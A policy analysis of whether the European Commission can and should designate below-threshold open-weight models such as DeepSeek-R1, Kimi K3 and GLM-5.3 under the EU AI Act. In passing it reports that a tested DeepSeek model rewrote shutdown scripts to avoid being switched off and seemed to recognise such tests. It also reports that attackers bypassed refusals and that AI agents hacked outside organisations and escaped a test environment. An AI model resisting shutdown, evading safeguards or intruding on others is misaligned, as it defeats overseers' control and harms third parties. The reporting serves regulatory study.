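A general score can also miss the abilities that matter most for safety. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, could help people through certain stages of causing biological harm. Tests of mathematics and short programs would not measure that ability.

A companion study by one of the three experts behind the general score, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), addresses this gap. It proposes a "dual trigger" that combines general capability with results on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful behaviour or skills. Every model would first take the inexpensive capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a minimum level would then take detailed tests for particular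 dangers, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Models intended for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis would also take the detailed tests, whatever their general score.

It isn't entirely clear whether a model would have to set off both triggers or only one. The recommendation is for a combination, but Vanschoren also wants to find models that are dangerous without being among the most capable. Requiring both would fit the legal reading in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), where high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for the systemic-risk class. A safety trigger that worked alone would be harder to reconcile with the Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

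Vanschoren considers the tests for cybersecurity fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, a model tries to talk another model into sending it money, which is very different from deceiving people on a large scale. A survey he cites covers 144 safety datasets, but many address very narrow questions or contain unreliable items written by language models. He therefore wants human experts to probe the models as well, and he wants more funding for better tests.

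A good result on a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses harmful requests offers little reassurance about an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can undo its refusal training. A test of what the model can do when it doesn't refuse is more informative. Kimi K3 would probably set off a cyber trigger based on such a test, given its results in the joint British and American tests.

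### Before training or after it

Heim and Koessler prefer compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a capability test has to wait until the model exists. A developer could try to forecast benchmark scores from smaller models. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that the type of score they use tends to rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, but that it remains hard to predict what a particular model will be able to do.

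Testing a closed model late is a limited problem because, if the result is worrying, the provider can still add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model for every user at once. An open-weight developer can do this only until it publishes the weights. A regulator that tested DeepSeek-V3 a month after release could have required documentation and incident reports from DeepSeek, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

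The test would therefore have to take place between the end of training and publication. There is enough time. Under the study's cost limits, each benchmark should take one person no more than about three days, compared with weeks or months for a large training run. Z.ai waited two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights. But if a benchmark threshold were modelled on the current compute rule, the provider would have two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that its model had reached the threshold, and could publish the weights in the meantime.

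## Can the Commission designate a model that is below the threshold?

Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act lets the Commission designate an individual general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute and without a benchmark rule. This power has applied since August 2025, but the Commission had apparently not used it by early December 2026.

The text does not specify how much the Commission would have to prove. Some of the evidence it must consider barely exists for a model that people download and run themselves.

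### From first suspicion to court

The Commission can open a case on its own initiative, or the scientific panel can prompt it with a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact point for the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes.

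The Act is inconsistent about which alerts can lead to designation. Article 51(1)(b) refers to qualified alerts in general, but Article 52(4), on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, mentions only those on the first ground. On a strict reading of Article 52(4), the Commission could not designate a model based on an alert in which the panel reported that the model matched the frontier but identified no particular danger. This hardly matters in practice, because the Commission could use the panel's evidence to open a case on its own initiative.

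After an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers, but it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can ask the provider for documents and information and evaluate the model. If the model is open-weight, the Commission can download the weights itself, but it would still have to ask the provider about training data and customers.

Article 52 does not mention a hearing, but Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an institution to hear a person before taking an individual measure that would harm their interests, and to give reasons for its decision. Article 94 of the AI Act also gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which normally include at least ten working days to respond. It is less clear whether Article 94 covers designations, because it is in the Act's chapter on enforcement,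 not the one on classification.

The Commission then decides alone. Article 52 sets no deadline and requires no vote by the member states. Under Article 52(6), the Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

A provider whose model has been designated cannot use the rebuttal procedure in Article 52(2), which is only for models that meet the capabilities condition in Article 51(1)(a). Starting six months after the decision, it can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reopen the case. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

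A provider might have new reasons even without changing its model. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, a model that was level with the leader when designated would probably be about seven points behind by the time of the first request.

The provider also normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The designation stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. EU judges usually leave the Commission some discretion over complex technical assessments, but they check its facts and reasoning and interpret the law themselves.

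Models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If that includes DeepSeek-R1 and the original Kimi K2, designating either of them today would create no duties for another eight months.

### The seven criteria, applied to DeepSeek-R1

Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider, and Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces them in full. The annex doesn't weight them or specify how many a model must meet. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an "overall assessment", so a model can fall short on some criteria and still be designated. The Commission can specify and update the criteria through delegated acts.

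| Criterion | Public evidence on DeepSeek-R1 | Points towards designation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 671 billion in total, 37 billion active | Yes, if the total counts |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text, by DeepSeek's count | Weakly |
| (c) Training compute, or cost, time or energy | 3.5 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2.8 million chip-hours | No |
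| (d) Types of input and output | Text only | Neither way |
| (e) Benchmarks, autonomy, adaptability and tools | Three points behind o1 on Epoch AI's index at release | Yes in January 2025, no longer |
| (f) Impact on the internal market through reach | No public count of business users in the EU | Unknown |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | No public figure for the EU | Unknown |

The annex doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters. R1 has many more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, which the compute presumption covers, but less than a tenth as many active ones. The annex also sets no size cut-off. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Act, states that advanced Chinese models with 70 billion parameters or more must meet all the systemic-risk duties, but the Act contains no such rule.

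R1's training text was about as large as Llama's. Its quality is harder to judge, because DeepSeek published the weights but not the text.

Training compute below the threshold counts against designation, but it can't be decisive. If it were, the Commission could never designate a model below the threshold, and its power to designate would add nothing to the compute presumption.

The fourth criterion includes state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output. Nobody seems to have set any, so the Commission would have to compare R1 with other text models.

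The strongest evidence for designating R1 is its capabilities, which came very close to o1's at release. A combined score like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed could also serve as evidence. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation. DeepSeek acknowledged at release that R1 was worse than V3 at calling external functions, so the case for designating it is weaker on tool use. That case would be stronger for Kimi K2, which Moonshot built to use tools.

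R1's benchmark results would have supported designation in January 2025, but the Commission didn't have the power yet. When the power took effect on 2 August 2025, R1 was 9.5 points behind the best closed model. The frontier has probably moved almost 20 points further since then. A decision today would have to rest on R1's impact, for which there is almost no public evidence.

### How to count the users of a downloaded model

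Criterion (f) is the only one in the annex that includes a number. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. That number is low, given that the EU has more than 30 million businesses. The presumption is also weaker than the one based on compute, because it applies to only one of the seven criteria.

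The provider of a closed model can look up the number in its customer records. Anyone can download R1's weights without registering with DeepSeek, so the company can count the customers of its own app and paid interface but not the businesses that run private copies.

The Act doesn't define a registered business user. On a narrow reading, only the developer's own customers count, so a model that many thousands of European businesses ran on their own servers might never reach 10,000. On a broad reading, a developer that posts its weights on a large repository could count as making them available to every business with an account there, because the words "made available to" don't require anyone to use the model. But even an obscure model would then be presumed to have a high impact on the day it was released, which the legislators are very unlikely to have intended. A more sensible approach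 would count the business customers of every cloud service that offers the model, but the developer may not have those figures.

The most detailed proposal for measuring reach is in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025). They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and consider access through both user interfaces and APIs, which let other software use the model. Providers above a reporting threshold would submit these figures, and the regulator would calibrate the level of reach that triggers classification.

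This works best where someone operates a service and can count its users. For private copies, a regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence such as download counts, which can be too high or too low. An automated system that fetches the same files 10,000 times adds 10,000 downloads for one user, while a bank that downloads the model once and gives 10,000 employees access adds only one. Counting is even harder when other people publish modified copies under new names. A survey asking a sample of European companies which models they run would probably give a better estimate, but it would be slower.

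It is also unclear whether to count people who use a model through another company's software. Huxiu, drawing partly on the *Financial Times*, reports that more companies in Europe are using DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models for some of their work, and that Siemens is building Qwen into its software for managing products from design to retirement. An engineer at one of Siemens' customers could then use Qwen every day without an Alibaba account. This may not count as direct interaction under Röttger and colleagues' definition, but a fault in the model could still affect the engineer's work.

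The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a clearer test. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* explains. The Commission has already designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under that law, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. That designation regulates a service rather than how developers build models, and a company's private copy of R1 has no public users to count toward the 45 million.

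### Are capabilities enough?

Article 51(1)(b) covers a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in route (a). The word "or" suggests that either is enough. Recital 111 supports this reading, because it treats a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market through its reach. If so, the Commission could designate a model by showing that its capabilities matched those of the leading models, without identifying a particular danger.

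Other parts of the Act suggest that the Commission would have to show systemic risk separately from high-impact capabilities. Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the EU market as well as a link to high-impact capabilities. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model "as presenting systemic risks", rather than just as having such capabilities. Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk, which would make no sense if those capabilities always implied systemic risk.

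The two readings can be partly reconciled if high-impact capabilities create a presumption of systemic risk that the provider can rebut. The Act works this way for models in route (a), and a provider facing designation could try to rebut the presumption at its hearing. This seems to be the best reading of the text, but no court has ruled on it.

It is more doubtful whether reach could be enough without frontier capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, includes risks from less advanced models that have "an equivalent impact". The Commission gives reach, scalability and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) as examples of how models below the threshold could pose systemic risks. Röttger and colleagues also consider such cases. A biased model that millions of people use could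 do widespread harm even if it were well behind the leading models.

A designation based on reach alone would be the easiest kind to challenge, because Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* criticises this limit because mass discrimination or large-scale errors can come from many kinds of model, and it argues that the criteria in Annex XIII are also too closely tied to high-impact capabilities. The Commission could reply that the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) would have no effect if only capabilities mattered.

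It is also unclear what a model has to be equivalent to. Article 51(1)(b) refers back to high-impact capabilities, and so to the most advanced models. Recital 111 refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", which could mean any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The difference matters for R1, which is far behind the best models of 2026 but outscores GPT-4, a model above the threshold. However, EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles and don't let them override the articles, so the Commission would be unwise to rely on the recital's lower standard.

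The safest decision would satisfy every reading by showing that the model was close to the leading models when the Commission decided, describing a specific way it could cause serious harm, and including whatever evidence existed of its use in the EU. For a recent open-weight model, the harm would probably be easiest to show in cybersecurity, where British and American government testers have published results.

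### ESM3, a parallel case from biology

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* examines how the same power would apply to a very different model, EvolutionaryScale's ESM3. ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest, which helps researchers design new proteins. It comes in three sizes, and anyone can download the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

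The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps and says ESM3 could make four of them easier. It says its ratings are subjective and have not been tested by experiment. It also cites other researchers who doubt that current biology models add much real-world risk.

ESM3 has a stronger case for designation than R1 on the criterion of input and output types, because Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example. The paper also counts ESM3's leading position in protein design as a high-impact capability. This requires comparing ESM3 with other biology models, since it can't write essays or computer programs. The annex gives some support for that comparison because it refers to thresholds for each type of input and output.

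The main obstacle to designating ESM3 is the earlier question of whether it is a general-purpose model, the only kind the Commission can designate. The guidelines normally expect such a model to generate language, images or video, which ESM3 doesn't do. They also give models built for physical systems as an example of what falls outside the definition. However, Recital 98 associates generality with at least a billion parameters and training on a large amount of data, and the open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters.

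The compute figure causes a further problem. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, along with 771 billion training tokens. But the usual formula gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

less than a hundredth of that. The published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an interface with safety filters. The version that anyone can download would then be well below even 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's guide figure for general-purpose models.

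The paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The quickest remedy it suggests is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate the model under Article 51(1)(b), preferably revising its guidelines as well. Amending the Act so that the Commission could designate any dangerous model, general-purpose or not, would be more robust but take much longer.

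R1 and Kimi K2 don't face this obstacle. Both generate language and are far above the guide figure, and nobody seriously disputes that they are general-purpose. Any argument over designating them would be about their capabilities and impact.

### The record up to December 2026

The Commission's pages on the scientific panel and on Article 52 don't mention any designation, qualified alert or published list. The Commission could have made a decision that doesn't appear there, but the Act requires the list to be public, so any designation should become public before long.

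The alert procedure is also new. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and Article 90 began to apply on 2 August. The panel's main tasks, according to the Commission, include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising it on classification. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the capability-score proposal.

So far, the panel and the AI Office have focused on the leading American companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and contributed to the questions the AI Office sent both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At its meeting on 23 November,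 the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects, which include evaluations, cyber risk, and chemical and biological risks.

The EU is also testing Chinese open-weight models to assess their capabilities and limitations, as part of its response to AI-driven cyber threats, according to *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026). The results could count as evidence under criterion (e), although nothing suggests that the Commission has begun a designation case.

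The missing list also matters for models above the threshold, because it should include those whose developers have notified the Commission. Mätzler reported that the AI Office has extra questions for providers of models in the class, so it evidently has some idea which models belong there. Until the office publishes the list, outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba has notified it about Qwen3.8, or DeepSeek about V4-Pro.

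## Should the Commission designate them?

The AI Act allows but doesn't require the Commission to designate a model. If DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3 met the legal conditions, the Commission would still have to decide whether the extra duties were worth the effort. That depends largely on whether the developer has already published the weights, because several of the duties lose most of their value after release.

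The public discussion began with DeepSeek's R1. In spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities. Out-Law, which obtained the statement, wrote in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that the Commission would very probably consider designating an app as popular as DeepSeek, whatever its training compute. Erben and colleagues wanted the Commission to raise the threshold in general and designate efficient models as exceptions.

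Regnier described a power without promising to use it. In the same statement, he noted that many models had probably passed the threshold already, which is a reason to cover fewer models.

### Equal capability, equal duties

An R1 update from May 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index, but the compute presumption covers only Claude. If the law is about what a model can do, it is hard to justify giving Anthropic four extra duties because it used more compute to reach a similar capability. The principle of technological neutrality, which Meyers and colleagues defend, also supports treating the two models alike. Designation is the only tool that would let the Commission do so without moving the threshold.

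The obvious objection to designating R1 is that it had fallen well behind the most advanced models by the time the Commission gained the power to do so. But so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the presumption still covers.

The Commission could end this unequal treatment by designating R1 or, if Anthropic tried to rebut the presumption, by releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the class. Releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits a relative standard better. The fairness argument is more persuasive for a new open model that scores within a few points of the best closed one at release, since both are then near the frontier and only one developer has to assess the risks.

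### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer loses most of its control over an open-weight model on the day it releases the weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek accepts that it has less influence over how people use a downloaded model and that the filters on its servers don't come with the weights.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured the effect of those filters. DeepSeek commissioned the study of this updated V4-Pro but had no say in the tests or findings. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters improved its resistance to attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. In another test, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without filters and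 12% with them. The shutdown figures are somewhat uncertain because the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test.

Concordia AI ran its tests only through an API, so they don't show what people could do by retraining the weights. The difference between the filtered service and a downloaded copy could therefore be larger than those tests suggest.

### Marginal risk

Opponents of designation can reply that the relevant danger is marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to what people can already get. In its risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek itself commits to recording each model's marginal contribution to a risk, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

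On this measure, V4 Pro 0813 looks fairly harmless. Concordia AI compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found its dangerous capabilities below those of both the best open and the best closed models in cyber offence, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. An attacker looking for an open model would therefore now have better choices. V4 Pro 0813 could help users find and exploit security flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

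Price complicates that conclusion, because a model that is no more capable than the best one available can still make attacks much cheaper. The original V4-Pro got less far than GLM-5.2 in UK AISI's simulated attacks, but an attacker could make almost 39 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2.

The argument is weakest for the strongest open model in a dangerous field. Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American cyber tests, so its release gave attackers something they couldn't already download. Better closed models existed, but most attackers can only use those with safeguards in place. K3 and GLM-5.3 should therefore be compared with earlier open models, and both added risk relative to those.

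Marginal risk is close to a decisive argument against designating R1 and the original Kimi K2. Anyone can download stronger models, and new duties for the 2025 versions would not make the stronger models safer.

### What the duties can do after release

By the time the Commission acts, copies of a popular open model may be on thousands of machines. A duty to protect the weights from theft is pointless if the developer gives them away, and a new safeguard affects only the people who choose to download a new version.

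Other duties keep some of their value. DeepSeek's policy commits it to monitoring public reports and research about its released models and to accepting feedback, but designation would require it to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The AI Office could then learn of a flaw that caused harm at one company before it caused harm at another.

Designation would also remove the open-source exemption, if DeepSeek qualifies for it, and oblige the company to give documentation to businesses that build on its models. DeepSeek's disclosure could improve, as Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

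Designation would be most useful for updates. The Commission treats later updates as part of the same model, so designating one version should also cover its successors on the same base. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the base of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. If the Commission had designated GLM-5.2 within about two months of its release, Z.ai would have had a legal duty to assess GLM-5.3's new hacking capabilities. Instead, Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights for two weeks.

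This answers much of the objection that designation comes too late, but only for models that their developers are still improving. It has little relevance to R1, since DeepSeek has moved to a new base model with V4.

### Before the next release

An entirely new base model is harder to designate in time. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model may exclude one that is still in development, so a decision to designate an unreleased model would be open to challenge. Euronews reports that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised a similar question about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

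The Commission would also have to know that the model existed. A provider below the compute threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, and DeepSeek publishes model cards describing each model and its evaluation at release. Even a two-week pause like Z.ai's would be too short for a designation, because the provider's hearing alone could take that long.

The Commission can say in advance which results would lead it to open a case. For example, if it published a standard for cyber capability, a developer could test its model and, if the model met the standard, expect designation soon after release. This would give developers a reason to prepare the risk assessment before publishing the weights, though it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing them.

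### What designation would add to DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's policy is a good test of the case for designation, because it already promises much of what the Act would require. The published 12-page summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the policy applies to models DeepSeek has developed but not released.

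For each area, DeepSeek evaluates what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It then compares the model with the strongest open models and the leading closed ones and puts it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
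| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the risk comes to a red line, strict safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | An analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red line, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. If the remaining risk is too high, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The company tests every model it plans to publish with its server-side filters switched off. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it also approves online services and weight releases separately, so a model could be available through its app but not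 for download.

In one respect, the policy suits models with one dangerous skill better than the Act's definition does. DeepSeek grades each risk area separately and ignores a model's overall ranking, as 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*. A model with average general ability but exceptional hacking skills would therefore face the stricter rules. If DeepSeek ever put a model in L3, it would also be conceding that the model meets a standard close to the Act's test for high-impact capabilities in at least one area. The Commission could use that as evidence, which gives DeepSeek a reason to avoid the label.

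The L1 tier turns the marginal-risk argument into a rule and has the same weaknesses. Suppose DeepSeek judged cyber risk only by ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. With GLM-5.2's 24% as the best open result, a new DeepSeek model scoring 30% would be in L2 and need the committee's approval. With Kimi K3's 32% as the best, the same model would be in L1. DeepSeek could then publish it under less strict requirements because of another company's release, even though the model would be just as able to attack a browser.

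If every open developer followed this rule, the least cautious one would set the standard for the rest. The policy requires DeepSeek to record both a model's cumulative and marginal contributions to a risk, but the tier depends on the comparison with other models.

Based on Concordia AI's findings, V4 Pro 0813 would probably be in L1 in every area, even though attackers easily got around its refusals. Concordia AI warns against treating such a result as proof of safety, because a model with weaker dangerous capabilities can still be riskier to deploy.

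Most of the difficult decisions under DeepSeek's policy depend on judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on experts instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including safety, legal, product and operations, and it invites outside experts only when it considers that necessary. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, but 刘 doubts that companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

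Designation would mainly add outside control.

| | Under DeepSeek's policy | Added by designation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk testing | The company promises tests in four areas | A legal duty to test, with fines for breaches |
| Safety margins | Internal records | A risk assessment that the AI Office can examine |
| Decision to publish | The company's committee | No EU approval, but a duty to reduce systemic risks |
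| Problems after release | The company follows reports and accepts feedback | A duty to report serious incidents |
| Changes to the policy | The company decides | Legal duties remain |

The last row matters because DeepSeek's openness about risk is recent. Digitimes, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an earlier evaluation of frontier risks without disclosing its scope or timing. The new policy is a large improvement, but DeepSeek could weaken it at any time. It also covers only DeepSeek, while the open models with the strongest cyber results came from Z.ai and Moonshot.

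### European companies that use these models

Nobody can remotely switch off a model that runs on a company's own servers, so European companies have good reasons to worry about anything that might cut off their supply of open models. In June 2026, US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline around the world. Huxiu reports that the episode deeply affected how European businesses think about foreign suppliers, and that President Macron warned about the damage the US could do by switching off access overnight.

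The savings can also be large. Huxiu reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, and that Lindy cut the cost of running models by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, wrote in August that adopting Chinese open models had never been more attractive for Europe.

Designation wouldn't ban a model or put duties on companies that only use it, and existing copies would keep working. But a developer might keep its next model out of Europe to avoid the duties. Huxiu adds that Chinese developers who commit to EU rules could run into Chinese restrictions on exporting frontier weights. These risks are hard to estimate, but they are a reason to designate a few models with strong evidence against them rather than every capable open model.

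Dependence on these models is also an argument for supervision. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry companies may be taking on significant risks without knowing it, including through open-source software that relies on Chinese AI. Documentation from the developer would help such companies, and designation would give them a right to it.

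*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) advises policymakers to base their decisions on detailed knowledge of how people deploy open models. A survey of European companies would help the Commission judge how much harm could come from losing these models or from a serious flaw in them.

### A unit of 36 people

Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The office is already busy with the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and Uuk describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. To designate a model, the Commission must gather evidence and hear the provider, and it may have to defend its decision in court. If the provider has no office or assets in the EU, the Commission may also struggle to enforce the duties that follow.

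Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, he complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. His complaint was about closed American models, but the same problem exists for open models below the threshold, whose developers have no duty to report such incidents.

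Designating a prominent open model may take a manageable amount of work. British and American government testers, Concordia AI and Epoch AI have already published much of the evidence on capabilities, and anyone can repeat tests on the weights. After designation, the developer must do most of the evaluation. The unit could handle one or two well-chosen cases more easily than a review of every efficient model, and a strong first case would reduce the risk of a court ruling that narrows the Commission's power to designate models.

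### Testing without designation

EU bodies can test open models without making any legal decision. In October 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Joint Research Centre confirmed that they were testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). Business AM's *Europese agentschappen onderzoeken Chinese AI-modellen en hun veiligheidsrisico's* (2026) adds that security experts are building a specialised test environment for critical sectors.

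Open-weight models are easier to test than closed ones because ENISA can download the files on the day of release, without the developer's cooperation. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that ENISA has tested two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but only after getting late access.

Testing is the better way to tell a hospital or power company whether a model is safe enough to use. It also avoids having to decide whether a model counts as one of the most advanced, because a test can measure how dangerous a model is without comparing it to others. But testing gives the developer no duties, reveals little about the training data, and normally starts after the weights are public. The EU should therefore test open models routinely and designate them only when the results justify it.

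Voluntary commitments are a less promising substitute. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026, but Huxiu reports that no Chinese developer of large models was among them. That code doesn't cover systemic risk, so their absence is only weak evidence of how they would respond to a voluntary testing scheme.

### Rules for developers instead of models

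Another approach is to regulate the company. A law could require any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year to keep a risk policy for all its models, test each one before release, and report serious incidents. DeepSeek's policy already works roughly like this, except that no regulator supervises it.

Such a rule would cover a new model before release, a small model with an unexpected dangerous skill, and an update that gains new abilities through post-training. It would also remove most disputes about FLOP, such as whether to count the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's specialists. Developers would know in advance that the rules applied to them, which they can't know under designation.

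The spending limit would be hard to define and verify. The Commission could have difficulty assessing a Chinese company that publishes no accounts, and a small developer could stay below the limit by distilling someone else's model. A large company that trained only harmless models would also need some exemption, which would bring back a test for each model.

Unlike the size tests in California and New York, such a rule would apply regardless of training compute, so it could cover efficient models. But the AI Act attaches these duties to models, so the EU would have to amend the Act. Designation is the more realistic option for the next few years.

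### Which models to designate

The evidence is against designating the 2025 models (DeepSeek-V3, R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5). They are now far behind the frontier, people can download better ones, and designation would probably create no duties for most of them until August 2027. The Commission should reconsider only if it finds that one of them is causing serious harm or that a very large part of the European economy depends on it.

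Small efficient models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next should get routine testing rather than designation. They are not near the frontier in general ability, and designating each one would quickly use up the unit's capacity. An exception would make sense for a small model that matched the leading models in a dangerous field, although the Act's focus on high-impact capabilities might make that designation hard to defend.

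For most of the 2026 flagships, the Commission should begin with the compute presumption. Qwen3.8 is very probably above 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission should ask Alibaba for its compute figures and classify the model if they confirm this. It should do the same with Moonshot for Kimi K3. If K3 is below the threshold, its results in the government cyber tests would give the Commission a good case for designation. The main legal weakness of that case would be how far K3 trails the best closed models.

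V4-Pro is a poor candidate for designation based on its capabilities, since it trails both the best closed models and the best open ones. If its status depends on how DeepSeek counts the compute used to train its specialist models, the Commission should settle how that compute is counted.

GLM-5.3 would be the strongest candidate for designation if Z.ai could show that the model's training compute was below the threshold. It is the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, and Z.ai has been releasing improved versions of the same base model. Designation would therefore give the company duties for its next update as well as for the weights already public. The Commission should first run its own tests, because estimates of how close GLM-5.3 came to the frontier differ.
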